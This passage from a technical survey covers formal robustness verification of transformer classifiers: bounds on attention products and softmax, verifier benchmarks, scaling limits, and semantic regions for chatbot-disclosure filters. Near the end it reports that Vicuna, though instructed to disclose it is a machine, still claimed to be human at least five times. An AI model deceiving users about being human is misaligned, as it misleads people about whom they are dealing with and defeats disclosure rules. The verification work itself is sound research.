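Each plane is exact at a corner where the other is off by 4. Both planes are valid upper bounds, so their average, q + 1, is too, and it is never off by more than 2.

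PROVER and DeepPrism are designed to keep the volume between plane and surface small for LSTM gates. Here that volume is the same for both planes and for every weighted average of them, so it can't be used to choose among them. Which one gives the better proof depends on where in the rectangle the classifier comes closest to changing its answer, and on how the later layers use the product.

A plane can have an error as large as the width of q's range times the width of k's range, so errors compound from layer to layer, as they do between the time steps of an LSTM.

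### The first transformer verifiers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. The verifier uses linear bounds and back-substitution, much as DeepPoly does, and always takes the first upper plane and the first lower plane given above. These planes have simple formulas, so the verifier avoids the gradient descent search that makes POPQORN slow.

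For softmax, it bounds the exponential, the sum and the reciprocal of the sum in turn, then treats the final multiplication as another product. This is sound, but each step adds some error. The error is largest with plain intervals. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, their exponentials lie between 0.37 and 2.72, and the reciprocal of their sum lies between 0.18 and 1.36. Multiplying these ranges gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, though a weight can't exceed 1 and the true range is 0.12 to 0.88.

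Back-substitution through attention takes a lot of computation because each output token depends on every input token. For a sentence of n tokens, the verifier would have to propagate n sets of coefficients backwards for each of n tokens. Shi and colleagues instead work forwards through the attention layers, storing linear bounds on the neurons in terms of the perturbed word embeddings. Back-substitution from a later layer stops when it reaches attention and uses the stored bounds. This reduces the computation in the backward pass by a factor of n and, according to the paper, leaves the bounds comparably tight.

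They tested the method on sentiment classifiers, letting the embedding of each perturbed word vary within a ball of radius ε. The bounds are much tighter than those of IBP and reflect how important each word is to the sentiment.

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes. The noise terms of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, so it can only enclose a round ball of embeddings in a larger shape. DeepT's "multi-norm" zonotopes add noise terms that share a limit, for example that their squares sum to at most 1, which describes the ball exactly. Products still need a relaxation. In the example above, q = e₁ and k = 1 + e₂, so the product is e₁ + e₁e₂. The simplest rule replaces e₁e₂ with a new noise term between −1 and 1, which places the product between q − 1 and q + 1. The lower bound is the average of the two lower planes, and the upper bound is the average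 of the two upper planes.

Later work concentrated on softmax. Wei and colleagues (2023) bounded each attention weight from below by a convex function and from above by a concave one. GaLileo (2024) fits linear bounds to functions of several variables, such as softmax, without first breaking them into steps. Liao and colleagues (2023) avoided softmax by verifying transformers that use sparsemax, a similar function made of linear pieces. Their approach allows an exact answer but scales less well, as Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) note in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

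### Mixing the planes: BuFFeT and its relatives

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes two abstract domains whose bounds have adjustable parameters. The first encloses a product of two numbers between quadratic surfaces, then uses planes tangent to these surfaces as bounds. A plane tangent to an upper surface that curves downwards never falls below that surface, so the verifier can move the point of contact to improve the proof without making it unsound.

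Liu and colleagues call their verifier BuFFeT. They start from the observation that the tightest upper bound is whichever of the two upper planes is lower at each point. This minimum isn't a plane, and carrying every combination of planes through the network would take exponential time. They rewrite it with a ReLU:

> min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

An upper bound on the whole expression needs only a lower bound on the ReLU, and α·z is a lower bound on ReLU(z) for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting it gives

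> (1 − α)·U₁ + α·U₂

which is a weighted average of the two planes. Setting α = 0 recovers the choice of Shi and colleagues, and α = 1 gives the other plane. PROVER already mixed candidate planes in this way for LSTM gates, and the mix would be sound without any mention of a ReLU. The rewriting is useful mainly because it lets a transformer verifier borrow methods for choosing α from the large literature on ReLU networks.

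BuFFeT has two versions. r-BuFFeT uses DeepPoly's rule for the lower bound of a ReLU. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, this rule sets α to 0 when |l| is larger than |u|, and to 1 when |u| is larger. o-BuFFeT instead adjusts every α in the network by gradient descent to raise the proved margin.

As printed, however, the rule in r-BuFFeT can never select a plane. In the example, U₁ − U₂ = 2q − 2k + 2, which ranges from −4 to 4. Working out the general case by hand shows that, for every rectangle, the difference ranges from minus the rectangle's area to plus its area, and the lower planes behave the same way. So |l| always equals |u|, and neither condition holds. Since r-BuFFeT's results differ from the baseline's, the program must choose between the planes some other way. It may always take the second plane in a tie, or it may bound U₁ − U₂ in terms of the input words, on which q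 and k both depend, so that the range is no longer symmetric, and either method would be sound.

Liu and colleagues tested ten text classifiers, five trained on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and five on Yelp reviews. Each group had four standard transformers, with one, two, three and six layers, and a version of TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The standard transformers each had eight heads and a width of 512, while the TinyBERT version had four layers, 12 heads and a width of 312. Accuracy was between 80.9% and 83.2% on the film sentences and about 91% on Yelp. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the tested sentences.

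Each network had 140 tasks, for 1,400 in total. In each task, the embedding of a single word could change by up to ε, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to its entries. The verifiers searched for the largest ε for which they could prove that the classification would not change.

With one layer, both versions performed about as well as the baseline, the method of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, r-BuFFeT's proved radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT's was up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. r-BuFFeT did worse than the baseline in a few cases, and o-BuFFeT did worse in one. Since α = 0 reproduces the baseline, o-BuFFeT would never do worse at a given ε if the optimisation started there and kept the best result. However, the paper plots one example run with random starting values.

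The gains are costly, as the average times in seconds for film sentences show:

| Network | Baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

The 140 tasks for the six-layer network take 16 minutes each on two GPUs, or about 38 hours in total. r-BuFFeT takes only slightly longer than the baseline, so it may be the better choice for checking many sentences.

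A smaller comparison tested tighter bounds on both the products and softmax. On the three-layer film-sentence model at a fixed ε, replacing the baseline's softmax bounds with those of Wei and colleagues raised the proved margin by 1.18% on average. o-BuFFeT raised it by 0.46%, and the two together by 1.61%. These average gains in margin at one radius can't be compared directly with the best-case gains in radius, but they make it doubtful that the choice of planes is always the main source of looseness. o-BuFFeT ran for only 100 optimisation steps here, though, and in one of the paper's examples it needed about 800 to complete a proof that the baseline couldn't.

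### An exact bound for softmax

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) solve the softmax part of the problem exactly in *Vertex-Softmax*. They assume the verifier already has an interval for each score and a fixed number cⱼ that measures how much token j's value contributes to the margin. They then find the smallest weighted average Σ aⱼcⱼ when every score can take any value in its interval.

If all other scores stay fixed, the average moves in only one direction as one score rises, so it can reach its minimum with every score at one end of its interval. With K tokens, this leaves 2ᴷ combinations. The average is smallest when the tokens with the smallest cⱼ have their highest scores and the others have their lowest, so the verifier can sort the tokens by cⱼ and check only the K + 1 ways to divide the list.

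Take three tokens with c = 1, 2 and 3, and let every score range from −1 to 1.

| Tokens given their highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| The first | 1.32 |
| The first two | 1.60 |
| All three | 2.00 |

The exact minimum is 1.32. A verifier that bounds each weight separately finds that every weight is at least 0.063. Multiplying that minimum by each of the values 1, 2 and 3 and adding the results gives a lower bound of only 0.38. A weighted average of these values can't fall below 1, but the separate bounds leave out the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

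No sound method that uses only the score intervals and the numbers cⱼ can improve on this result. Rezazadeh and Davoodi used it in a verifier that gets its intervals from CROWN, a tool whose linear bounds resemble DeepPoly's, and tested the verifier on image classifiers. They cut each image into patches, which take the place of words, and allowed every pixel to change by up to ε.

| Task | ε | Certified share, CROWN | Certified share, exact softmax |
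|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten types of clothing, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The first three rows give results as a share of correctly classified images. The last row gives them as a share of all images, of which the network classifies 70.8% correctly. That network has a complete transformer block, with attention followed by a feed-forward part. For each rival class, the verifier uses the better of CROWN's bound and its own.

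These gains are large, but none of them is for text, and every network has a single block without layer normalisation. The exact solution might help less in a deep text classifier. In the last layer of a six-layer network, the score intervals come from five layers of loose bounds, and solving softmax exactly doesn't narrow them.

The method is also faster, taking between 0.03 and 0.07 seconds per input in tests on small attention blocks. α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of its linear bounds much as o-BuFFeT tunes its planes, took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds. In one setting, branch and bound certified 50.0% of the inputs with a limit of ten minutes per input, while the exact softmax certified 62.5%. α-CROWN did better on a block with a residual connection, where it had more slopes to tune.

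### Bounding a whole head at once

Even perfect bounds on every product and every softmax can give a loose result. Let q = (x, x) and k = (y, −y), where x and y each lie between −1 and 1. The dot product is xy − xy, which is always 0. But a verifier that bounds the two products separately, with one unmixed plane for each, gets an upper bound of 4 on the sum. The best mix of planes lowers it to 2. No choice of planes can do better, because any plane above either product has a height of at least 1 at the centre of the square.

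*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines this loss. Methods that relax one operation at a time add up the largest second-order error of each operation, even when no single input causes all of those errors. The paper avoids this by bounding a whole attention head in one optimisation problem, with a new unknown for each product of two unknown quantities. In the example, the product xy becomes a single unknown that appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. To keep the new unknowns close to real products, the problem requires the matrix that contains them to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of true products is. The problem bounds the exponential in softmax from below by the exponential itself and from above by a straight line.

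As the perturbation radius shrinks, the bound's error is guaranteed to shrink with the square of the radius. Suppose the true output of an attention head can vary by 1 at some radius and the bound is too high by 0.4. At half the radius, the output varies by about 0.5 and the error is about 0.1, so the error falls from 40% of the variation to 20%. Ataei notes that nobody has established such a rate for the earlier verifiers based on linear bounds or zonotopes.

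Ataei also shows that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard when the query and the keys can all vary within boxes, even with two tokens. The hardness comes from the product of query and key, not from softmax alone. If the query is fixed, a fairly simple method finds the exact worst case. The head's output can exceed a number ρ exactly when the largest possible values of exp(sⱼ)·(hⱼ − ρ), added up over all tokens, have a positive sum, where sⱼ is token j's attention score and hⱼ is its value. Each token appears in only one term, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and then search for the smallest ρ that the output can't exceed.

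The same idea gives exact answers when each word must come from a list of permitted words, such as synonyms. For a 30-word sentence with five options per word, the verifier can go through the five possible queries and, for each one, evaluate about 150 options at every step of the search for ρ, instead of trying all 5³⁰ sentences. However, this only covers one head whose inputs are the listed words. From the second layer on, each token's vector depends on the whole sentence, so the possible inputs no longer form a short list.

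The experiments use every head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to 20. The perturbation applies to the token vectors after layer normalisation, so the certificate covers neither the normalisation nor the steps before it. The results cover parts of a real language model, but they don't prove that any text keeps its class.

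### Loose bounds or fragile networks

When a verifier fails to prove that a trained transformer is robust, it is hard to tell whether the bounds are too loose or the network is not robust, because exact methods are too slow to check. Researchers can instead build networks that are known to be robust and test whether the verifier can prove it.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) bound attention in two types of test instance. For softmax attention, they choose the model's weights and the input so that each token's highest-scoring partner stays the same under every permitted perturbation. They also calculate how much the attention output can change, and give the correct class a large enough lead that this change can't alter the classification. The second type uses linear attention, which replaces the exponentials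 with simpler functions. In these instances, one partner's attention weight is always at least a set multiple of the others' combined weight. If the multiple is 9, that partner has at least 90% of the total.

They ran five verifiers on 17 networks of the first type and 18 of the second, with a limit of ten minutes for each.

| Verifier | Softmax attention proved | Average time | Linear attention proved | Average time |
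|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 17 of 17 | 137.8 s | 18 of 18 | 95.6 s |
| NeuralSAT | 17 of 17 | 140.1 s | 18 of 18 | 69.7 s |
| PyRAT | 17 of 17 | 6.1 s | not supported | – |
| Marabou | not supported | – | not supported | – |
| nnenum | not supported | – | not supported | – |

So the tools proved every case for the networks they accepted. This counts against the idea that general-purpose verifiers always fail on attention, but the test was easy. A fairly crude calculation on paper had already shown that these networks are robust, so they had a wide margin, and a classifier trained on reviews may have a much smaller one.

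The paper also proposes measurements that help distinguish the two causes. One is the smallest margin among many sampled inputs, which is low when the network is close to changing its answer. Another is the gap between that margin and IBP's lower bound, divided by the margin. If the smallest sampled margin is 0.5 and IBP's bound is −4.5, this relative gap is 10.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran synthetic experiments that provide the data for a similar analysis of sentence length, although their paper doesn't do this analysis. They generated attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens and, for each length, recorded the average lower bound on the margin and the average gap between that bound and the margin under the best attack. Adding the two gives the average margin under attack. The certified share is calculated over all 600 trials at each length.

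| Tokens | Margin under attack | Proved lower bound | Gap | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.46 | 18.0% |
| 16 | 0.09 | −0.43 | 0.52 | 0.7% |
| 64 | 0.03 | −0.51 | 0.54 | 0% |
| 128 | 0.01 | −0.53 | 0.54 | 0% |

The lower bound falls by 0.33 between 4 and 128 tokens. About three quarters of this drop comes from the shrinking margin under attack, and the rest from looser bounds, so a better verifier could recover only part of it in these trials. The gap between the margin under attack and the lower bound, divided by that margin, grows from 1.8 to about 50, so this relative measure alone would make the verifier look much worse. The gap is wider at every length with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, and it grows faster, from 0.52 to 0.68.

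The BuFFeT results give direct evidence that loose bounds account for at least some of the small radii reported for deeper transformers. When o-BuFFeT proves a radius 3.6 times as large as the baseline's, the network is robust out to the larger radius, so the baseline underestimated the true radius by at least that factor. With a single layer, the two methods hardly differ. How much further the true radius extends is unknown, because Liu and colleagues don't report attacks on the same tasks.

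Troxell and colleagues also found that several verifiers reported counterexamples for networks that were provably robust, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for instance, when ε was 99.9% of the exact radius at which the class first changes. In a separate test on networks known not to be robust, a bug in one popular verifier produced false proofs of robustness. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

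### How large a transformer can be

The text classifiers in the BuFFeT experiments are among the larger transformers for which a verifier has produced end-to-end bounds, though they are small by current standards.

| Network | Layers | Width | What a verifier above has bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers with exact softmax | 1 | 16 or 32 in the full-block tests | The whole network, every pixel changing |
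| TinyBERT | 4 | 312 | The whole network, one word changing |
| Largest standard model in the BuFFeT tests | 6 | 512 | The whole network, one word changing |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | Single attention heads |
| BERT, base version | 12 | 768 | Nothing |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 126 | 16,384 | Nothing |

Liu and colleagues describe six-layer transformers and TinyBERT as widely deployed. TinyBERT is a fair example of a classifier for small devices, but it has only about 14.5 million parameters, roughly an eighth as many as BERT-base and less than a twenty-thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model. The standard models are also simpler than ordinary transformers because their layer normalisation doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This makes the normalisation affine, so the verifier handles it exactly, but a proof for such a model doesn't carry over to one trained with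 the usual normalisation.

Running times rise steeply with depth. The baseline takes 0.06 seconds for one layer and 11.38 seconds for six, about 190 times as long. Back-substitution stops at each attention layer, so the number of steps should grow roughly in proportion to the depth, which would explain only a factor of about six. The paper doesn't explain the rest of the increase. On film sentences, o-BuFFeT takes 65 to 97 times as long as the baseline at every depth, because each step of its optimisation repeats the whole calculation.

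The bounds also get looser with depth. Each layer passes the errors from its products to the next, where softmax applies an exponential to the resulting scores. A score interval of width 1 leaves the exponential uncertain by a factor of 2.7, and one of width 5 by a factor of almost 150. Beyond some radius, the bounds therefore become useless within a few layers. Below that radius, the same effect helps the verifier, because the errors shrink faster than the ranges as the ranges narrow.

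Longer texts take more computation to verify because the number of products of two uncertain quantities in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. An average IMDB review has 231 words. If each word is one token, the base version of BERT computes about a billion of these products to process it.

The linear bounds also take up memory, and they need more of it when more words may change. In the forward pass of Shi and colleagues, each neuron's bound has one coefficient for every entry of every perturbed embedding. For the same 231-word review, storing the lower bounds for one layer of width 768 at four bytes per number takes about half a gigabyte if one word may change and about 126 gigabytes if all of them may. The upper bounds take as much again. The BuFFeT experiments perturb one word at a time, but a proof for synonym substitutions throughout a review would have to let every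 word with a synonym change at once.

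## Whether the proved region contains real sentences with the same meaning

Many of the transformer proofs above concern balls of embeddings, in which most points don't stand for any word. This embedding gap can make a correct proof useless. The region may contain almost no sentences besides the original, or it may contain sentences that should receive a different label, in which case the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels them.

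Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A classifier should recognise this as a question about whether the chatbot is human. When asked to rephrase it, the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If both sentences lie in the same proved region, the classifier will classify them the same way. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) give this example in *NLP Verification*, where they try to measure how often rephrasing changes a sentence's meaning and how often proved regions include sentences with a different meaning.

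### How far away the synonyms are

Casadio and colleagues describe DeepT, the zonotope verifier for transformers, as designed for attacks that replace words with synonyms, but their survey table lists its perturbation set as an ε-ball. A proof for a ball covers a synonym only if the radius is at least the distance between the embeddings of the original word and the synonym.

The radii reported earlier give little reason to expect that the proved region contains real sentences with the same meaning, since La Malfa and colleagues' balls for embeddings of 100 numbers probably contained no second word. Whether a radius is large enough to include a synonym also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a synonym differs from the original word by 0.1 in each of 512 numbers. Its distance is 0.1 by the largest difference, about 2.3 by the Euclidean measure and 51.2 by the sum of the differences,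 which the BuFFeT experiments use. A radius of 1 includes the synonym only under the first measure.

A larger radius creates the opposite problem, because the ball may include words with different meanings. Ordinary embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "good" and "bad" often occur in similar ones. A ball around "good" that reaches "great" may therefore also contain "bad", and a classifier that is robust over the whole ball would have to give the same label whichever word appears. Anyone who reports a radius can check for both problems by listing the vocabulary words inside the ball. A zonotope verifier can also start from a box fitted to a synonym list, and a proof for that box covers the listed words.

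### Boxes around rewritten questions

Casadio and colleagues work with whole sentences from two datasets in which a missed question could have serious consequences. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 English sentences, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other contains 1,417 medical queries, which a chatbot might have to decline to answer, and 1,500 non-medical ones.

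Sentence-BERT, a transformer with 22 million parameters, turns each sentence into a single vector. It is trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. This version normally outputs 384 numbers per sentence, so another step has to shorten the vector to the 30 numbers that a small classifier takes as input. The classifier predicts whether the sentence belongs to the class that needs special handling. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,200 parameters.

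The verifier analyses only this classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpretation of the sentence. A proof that every vector in a region receives the same class therefore doesn't show that a misspelled question has a vector in that region. Checking that requires running Sentence-BERT on the misspelled question. Proofs for synonym boxes don't have this limitation, because they cover everything after the embedding table.

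To build a region, Casadio and colleagues take a training sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and use a program to rewrite it in several ways, such as deleting or repeating a word, swapping two words, adding a negation or changing a verb's tense. They embed the original and the rewritten versions as vectors, rotate the coordinates to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The rotation makes the box tighter. They call this box a semantic subspace. Other boxes use typos or sentence variations generated by Polyjuice, a language model.

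Even a tight box is mostly empty. The convex hull of seven vectors has at most six dimensions, so it has no volume in a 30-dimensional space, while the box around them usually does.

### Small regions are easy to prove but catch little

Casadio and colleagues compare these boxes with ε-cubes, in which each of the 30 numbers can change by up to ε. They use two measures:

- Verifiability is the percentage of regions for which the verifier proves that every vector receives the intended class.
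- Generalisability is the percentage of a separate collection of rewritten sentences whose vectors lie in at least one region.

The table gives both for classifiers with ordinary training. The verifier is ERAN, which builds on DeepPoly. The regions surround training sentences from the class that the classifier has to detect. The fitted boxes use word-level changes for the robot questions and Polyjuice for the medical queries.

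| Regions | Robot: proved | Robot: sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Fitted boxes | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

Someone who looked only at the share of regions proved would choose the smallest cubes, which are almost useless because they contain so few of the rewritten sentences. On the medical queries, 989 cubes contain only ten of the 11,209 rewritten sentences.

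ERAN proves ten times as many of the fitted medical boxes as of the larger cubes, even though the boxes have about 200 times the volume on average. This may be because a cube extends equally in all directions, including those in which rewriting a sentence hardly moves its vector, and some of these may lead towards the other class. Part of the difference comes from ERAN's loose bounds. Marabou, a slower verifier that can settle any question about a ReLU network given enough time, proves 37.96% of the larger medical cubes and 61.57% of the fitted boxes. The boxes hardly improve coverage, since they contain only 28 more medical sentences than the cubes.

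The robot results are much weaker. The boxes contain up to 47.67% of new sentences, but ERAN proves only 1.80% of the boxes and Marabou only 11.69%. Casadio and colleagues call the 47.67% encouraging and describe it as the share inside verified boxes, but it counts sentences in all the boxes, including those neither tool proved.

### Training on the boxes

To make more boxes provable, Casadio and colleagues train the classifier on difficult points inside them. The training program starts from a vector in the box and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, bringing it back whenever it leaves the box. The classifier then learns to give the resulting vector the correct class. These are Marabou's results on the fitted boxes:

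| Training | Robot: boxes proved | Medical: boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Rewritten sentences added to the data | 11.30% | 38.22% |
| Difficult points in cubes, ε = 0.05 | 41.93% | 66.22% |
| Difficult points in fitted boxes | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Training on the fitted boxes lowers test accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding the rewritten sentences to the training data doesn't help, probably because it trains the classifier to give the right answer at a few points and leaves the rest of the box unconstrained.

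Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of how sentences are rewritten is the key factor. The medical column supports this, but on the robot questions most of the gain comes from the cubes, which are built without that knowledge. With ERAN as the verifier, training on cubes gives the better result even on the medical boxes, 59.76% against 57.36%. Training on difficult points therefore matters more consistently than the choice of region for training.

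### Whether the unseen sentences are really unseen

In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues replace Polyjuice with Vicuna and build each box from up to 16 rewritten sentences: five with typos, six with word-level changes and up to five from Vicuna. This time they count only sentences inside boxes that Marabou has proved. For the last row, they first remove rewritten sentences that seem too different from the original.

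| Training | Robot: boxes proved | Robot: sentences in proved boxes | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: sentences in proved boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| On the boxes | 15.92% | 19.00% | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| On the filtered boxes | 21.89% | 21.65% | 73.47% | 70.60% |

The two medical percentages are almost the same in each of the first two rows. This would be expected if the sentences being counted were the ones used to build the boxes, since every unfiltered box contains the sentences it was built from. The totals are also consistent with this explanation. The collection has 15,530 medical sentences, exactly the number that went into the filter. The filter kept 96.2% of them, and 96.2% of 73.47% is 70.7%, almost exactly the reported 70.60%.

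If this explanation is right, the 70.60% mostly measures the share of boxes that were proved, and it gives little information about new medical queries. The two percentages differ more for the robot questions, perhaps because many of those questions are similar and their boxes overlap. A more demanding test would take questions that people wrote and that were not used to build the boxes, and count how many fall inside a proved box.

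### Whether rewriting changes the label

The method assumes that a rewritten sentence keeps its label. Two annotators checked this for 290 pairs of original and rewritten sentences. They rated similarity of meaning and grammar, and decided whether the original label still applied. These are the percentages of pairs for which they said it did:

| Sentences | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
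| Robot, typos and word changes | 88% | 85% |
| Robot, Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical, typos and word changes | 90% | 98% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

The annotators often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label. Their agreement score was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.43 for grammar. Casadio and colleagues attribute this partly to the robot questions, because it is debatable which of them call for disclosure. Both annotators gave one rewritten question a high score for similarity but said that its label had changed. The rewrite replaced "you" with "it" in a question about whether feeling emotions would make "you" a computer or a human.

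Vicuna also produced some odd medical queries. It turned "Where did my period go??" into a request for help finding a misplaced period, and "Hair loss!" into "Thou art bereft of thy tresses!" To a question about headaches after eating too little, it added an explanation involving low blood sugar that the user had not given.

The annotators judged the label wrong for 20% and 24% of Vicuna's robot questions. Each robot box contains about four such questions before filtering. At the lower rate, about 59% of the boxes would contain at least one mislabelled question if the errors were independent, and about 20% if they all fell in the same boxes. The annotators saw only 50 of these questions, so these estimates are rough, but the problem is clearly common.

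Casadio and colleagues use a third measure for such errors, the percentage of regions that contain at least one sentence from the other class. They originally called it falsifiability, but renamed it embedding error in *NLP verification*, the published version of the paper (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025). It is zero for the medical boxes and at most 0.09% (three out of 3,400) for the robot boxes.

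This is far lower than the human evaluation suggests, because the measure counts only rewritten versions of sentences that belonged to the other class from the start. If Vicuna turns a robot question into a question about something else, the measure still counts the result as a robot question. The denominator also includes boxes that Marabou failed to prove. Three errors among the roughly 744 proved boxes would be 0.4%. Some of the errors the measure counts may come from the data. For example, the dataset labels "are robot you you a" as not a robot question because it is ungrammatical, although shuffling the words of a real robot question could easily produce it.

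Human checking is slow, so Casadio and colleagues also filter sentences automatically. They keep a rewritten sentence if the cosine of the angle between its vector and the original's is above 0.6, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The filter makes more boxes provable, as the previous table shows, but it relies on the same kind of sentence encoder whose reliability is in question. With Sentence-BERT, it keeps 67% of Vicuna's robot questions, while with the largest encoder they tried, it keeps 82%. They also count shared words and word sequences, a method called ROUGE-N, but a good paraphrase can share very few words with the original.

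### The safeNLP benchmark

In 2024, Casadio and colleagues used this method to contribute the first text benchmark to VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues list it as safeNLP in the 2025 competition. CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes, and nnenum entered it, as did α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, which entered every benchmark.

The competition gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scales the other tools' scores accordingly. Tools earn points for counterexamples as well as proofs, so a tool's score on safeNLP is not the percentage of boxes it proved. The embedding gap affects counterexamples too. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on the vector that the tool supplies, and nobody has to find a sentence with that vector. A classifier can therefore fail on a box even if it classifies every real sentence inside it correctly.

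Casadio and colleagues' own comparison is more direct evidence of what the tools can prove. They ran all the verifiers on the same medical classifier, trained on the Polyjuice boxes, and the percentages are of the 989 regions around training queries.

| Verifier | Shape of the region | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73% |
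| CORA | Box | 29.10% |

The first two tools can both decide whether a property holds for a network this small, so Marabou must have left some true properties unproved, probably because it ran out of time. Changing the shape of the region from boxes to zonotopes, which fit the same sentences more closely, almost doubles the share that CORA proves. Marabou and α,β-CROWN don't accept zonotopes as input regions, so nobody knows how much zonotopes would improve their results.

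### What a narrow guarantee is good for

Casadio and colleagues propose putting the small classifier in front of a large language model. If the classifier recognises a question about the chatbot's identity, a fixed rule supplies the answer and the question does not reach the language model. A reliable filter would be valuable where the law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. When Casadio and colleagues instructed Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, to disclose this whenever asked, it still replied at least five times that it was human. Newer models may follow the instruction better, but they are far too large for the verifiers described above.

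This use also makes the second failure of the embedding gap less harmful. If a proved region contains an unrelated question, the user receives an unnecessary disclosure. The same error would be dangerous if the region were supposed to contain only safe questions, because the proof would then guarantee that a harmful question passes the filter. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter has to catch.

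The operator of such a chatbot could truthfully promise that every sentence whose vector lies in one of the listed boxes will trigger the disclosure. This promise is exact and an auditor can check it, but it is too narrow to guarantee that everyone who asks will get the disclosure, which is the purpose of a disclosure law.

Casadio and colleagues also suggest using the proved boxes alongside the classifier to catch more questions. This can't work, because a box counts as proved only if the classifier already catches every vector in it. The boxes do provide assurance before the system is deployed.

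The training that makes the boxes provable is more useful in this respect. Training with boxes built from Vicuna's sentences raised the share of robot questions the classifier caught in the test set from 91.29% to 98.63%, and the share of rewritten versions of those questions it caught from 71.86% to 94.66%. But the share of flagged sentences that really were robot questions fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. (A footnote in the paper swaps the definitions of these two measures, but the discussion uses them in the usual way.) These test results prove nothing about other questions, but they are closer to what a regulator would want to know than the number of proved boxes.

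One way to avoid empty regions is to state the property in terms of sentences from the start. Synonym lists, ARC's language of edits, and the certificates of AdaptDel (2025), which count edits to the text, all do this. A grammar could do the same for disclosure. R-U-A-Robot used one to generate some of its questions, and a verifier could try to prove that a classifier catches every question the grammar allows. The proof would have to include the step from words to vectors, so the classifier would need to be much smaller than Sentence-BERT or have a structure that suits the verifier, as an LSTM suits ARC.

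Even a property defined over sentences can require the wrong label. A certificate for one-word replacements covers the change from "Are you a robot?" to "Are you a plumber?" and also the change from "a good film" to "a bad film". A chatbot that answers "Are you a plumber?" by saying it is a machine does little harm, but a sentiment classifier that gives "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label is wrong about one of them.
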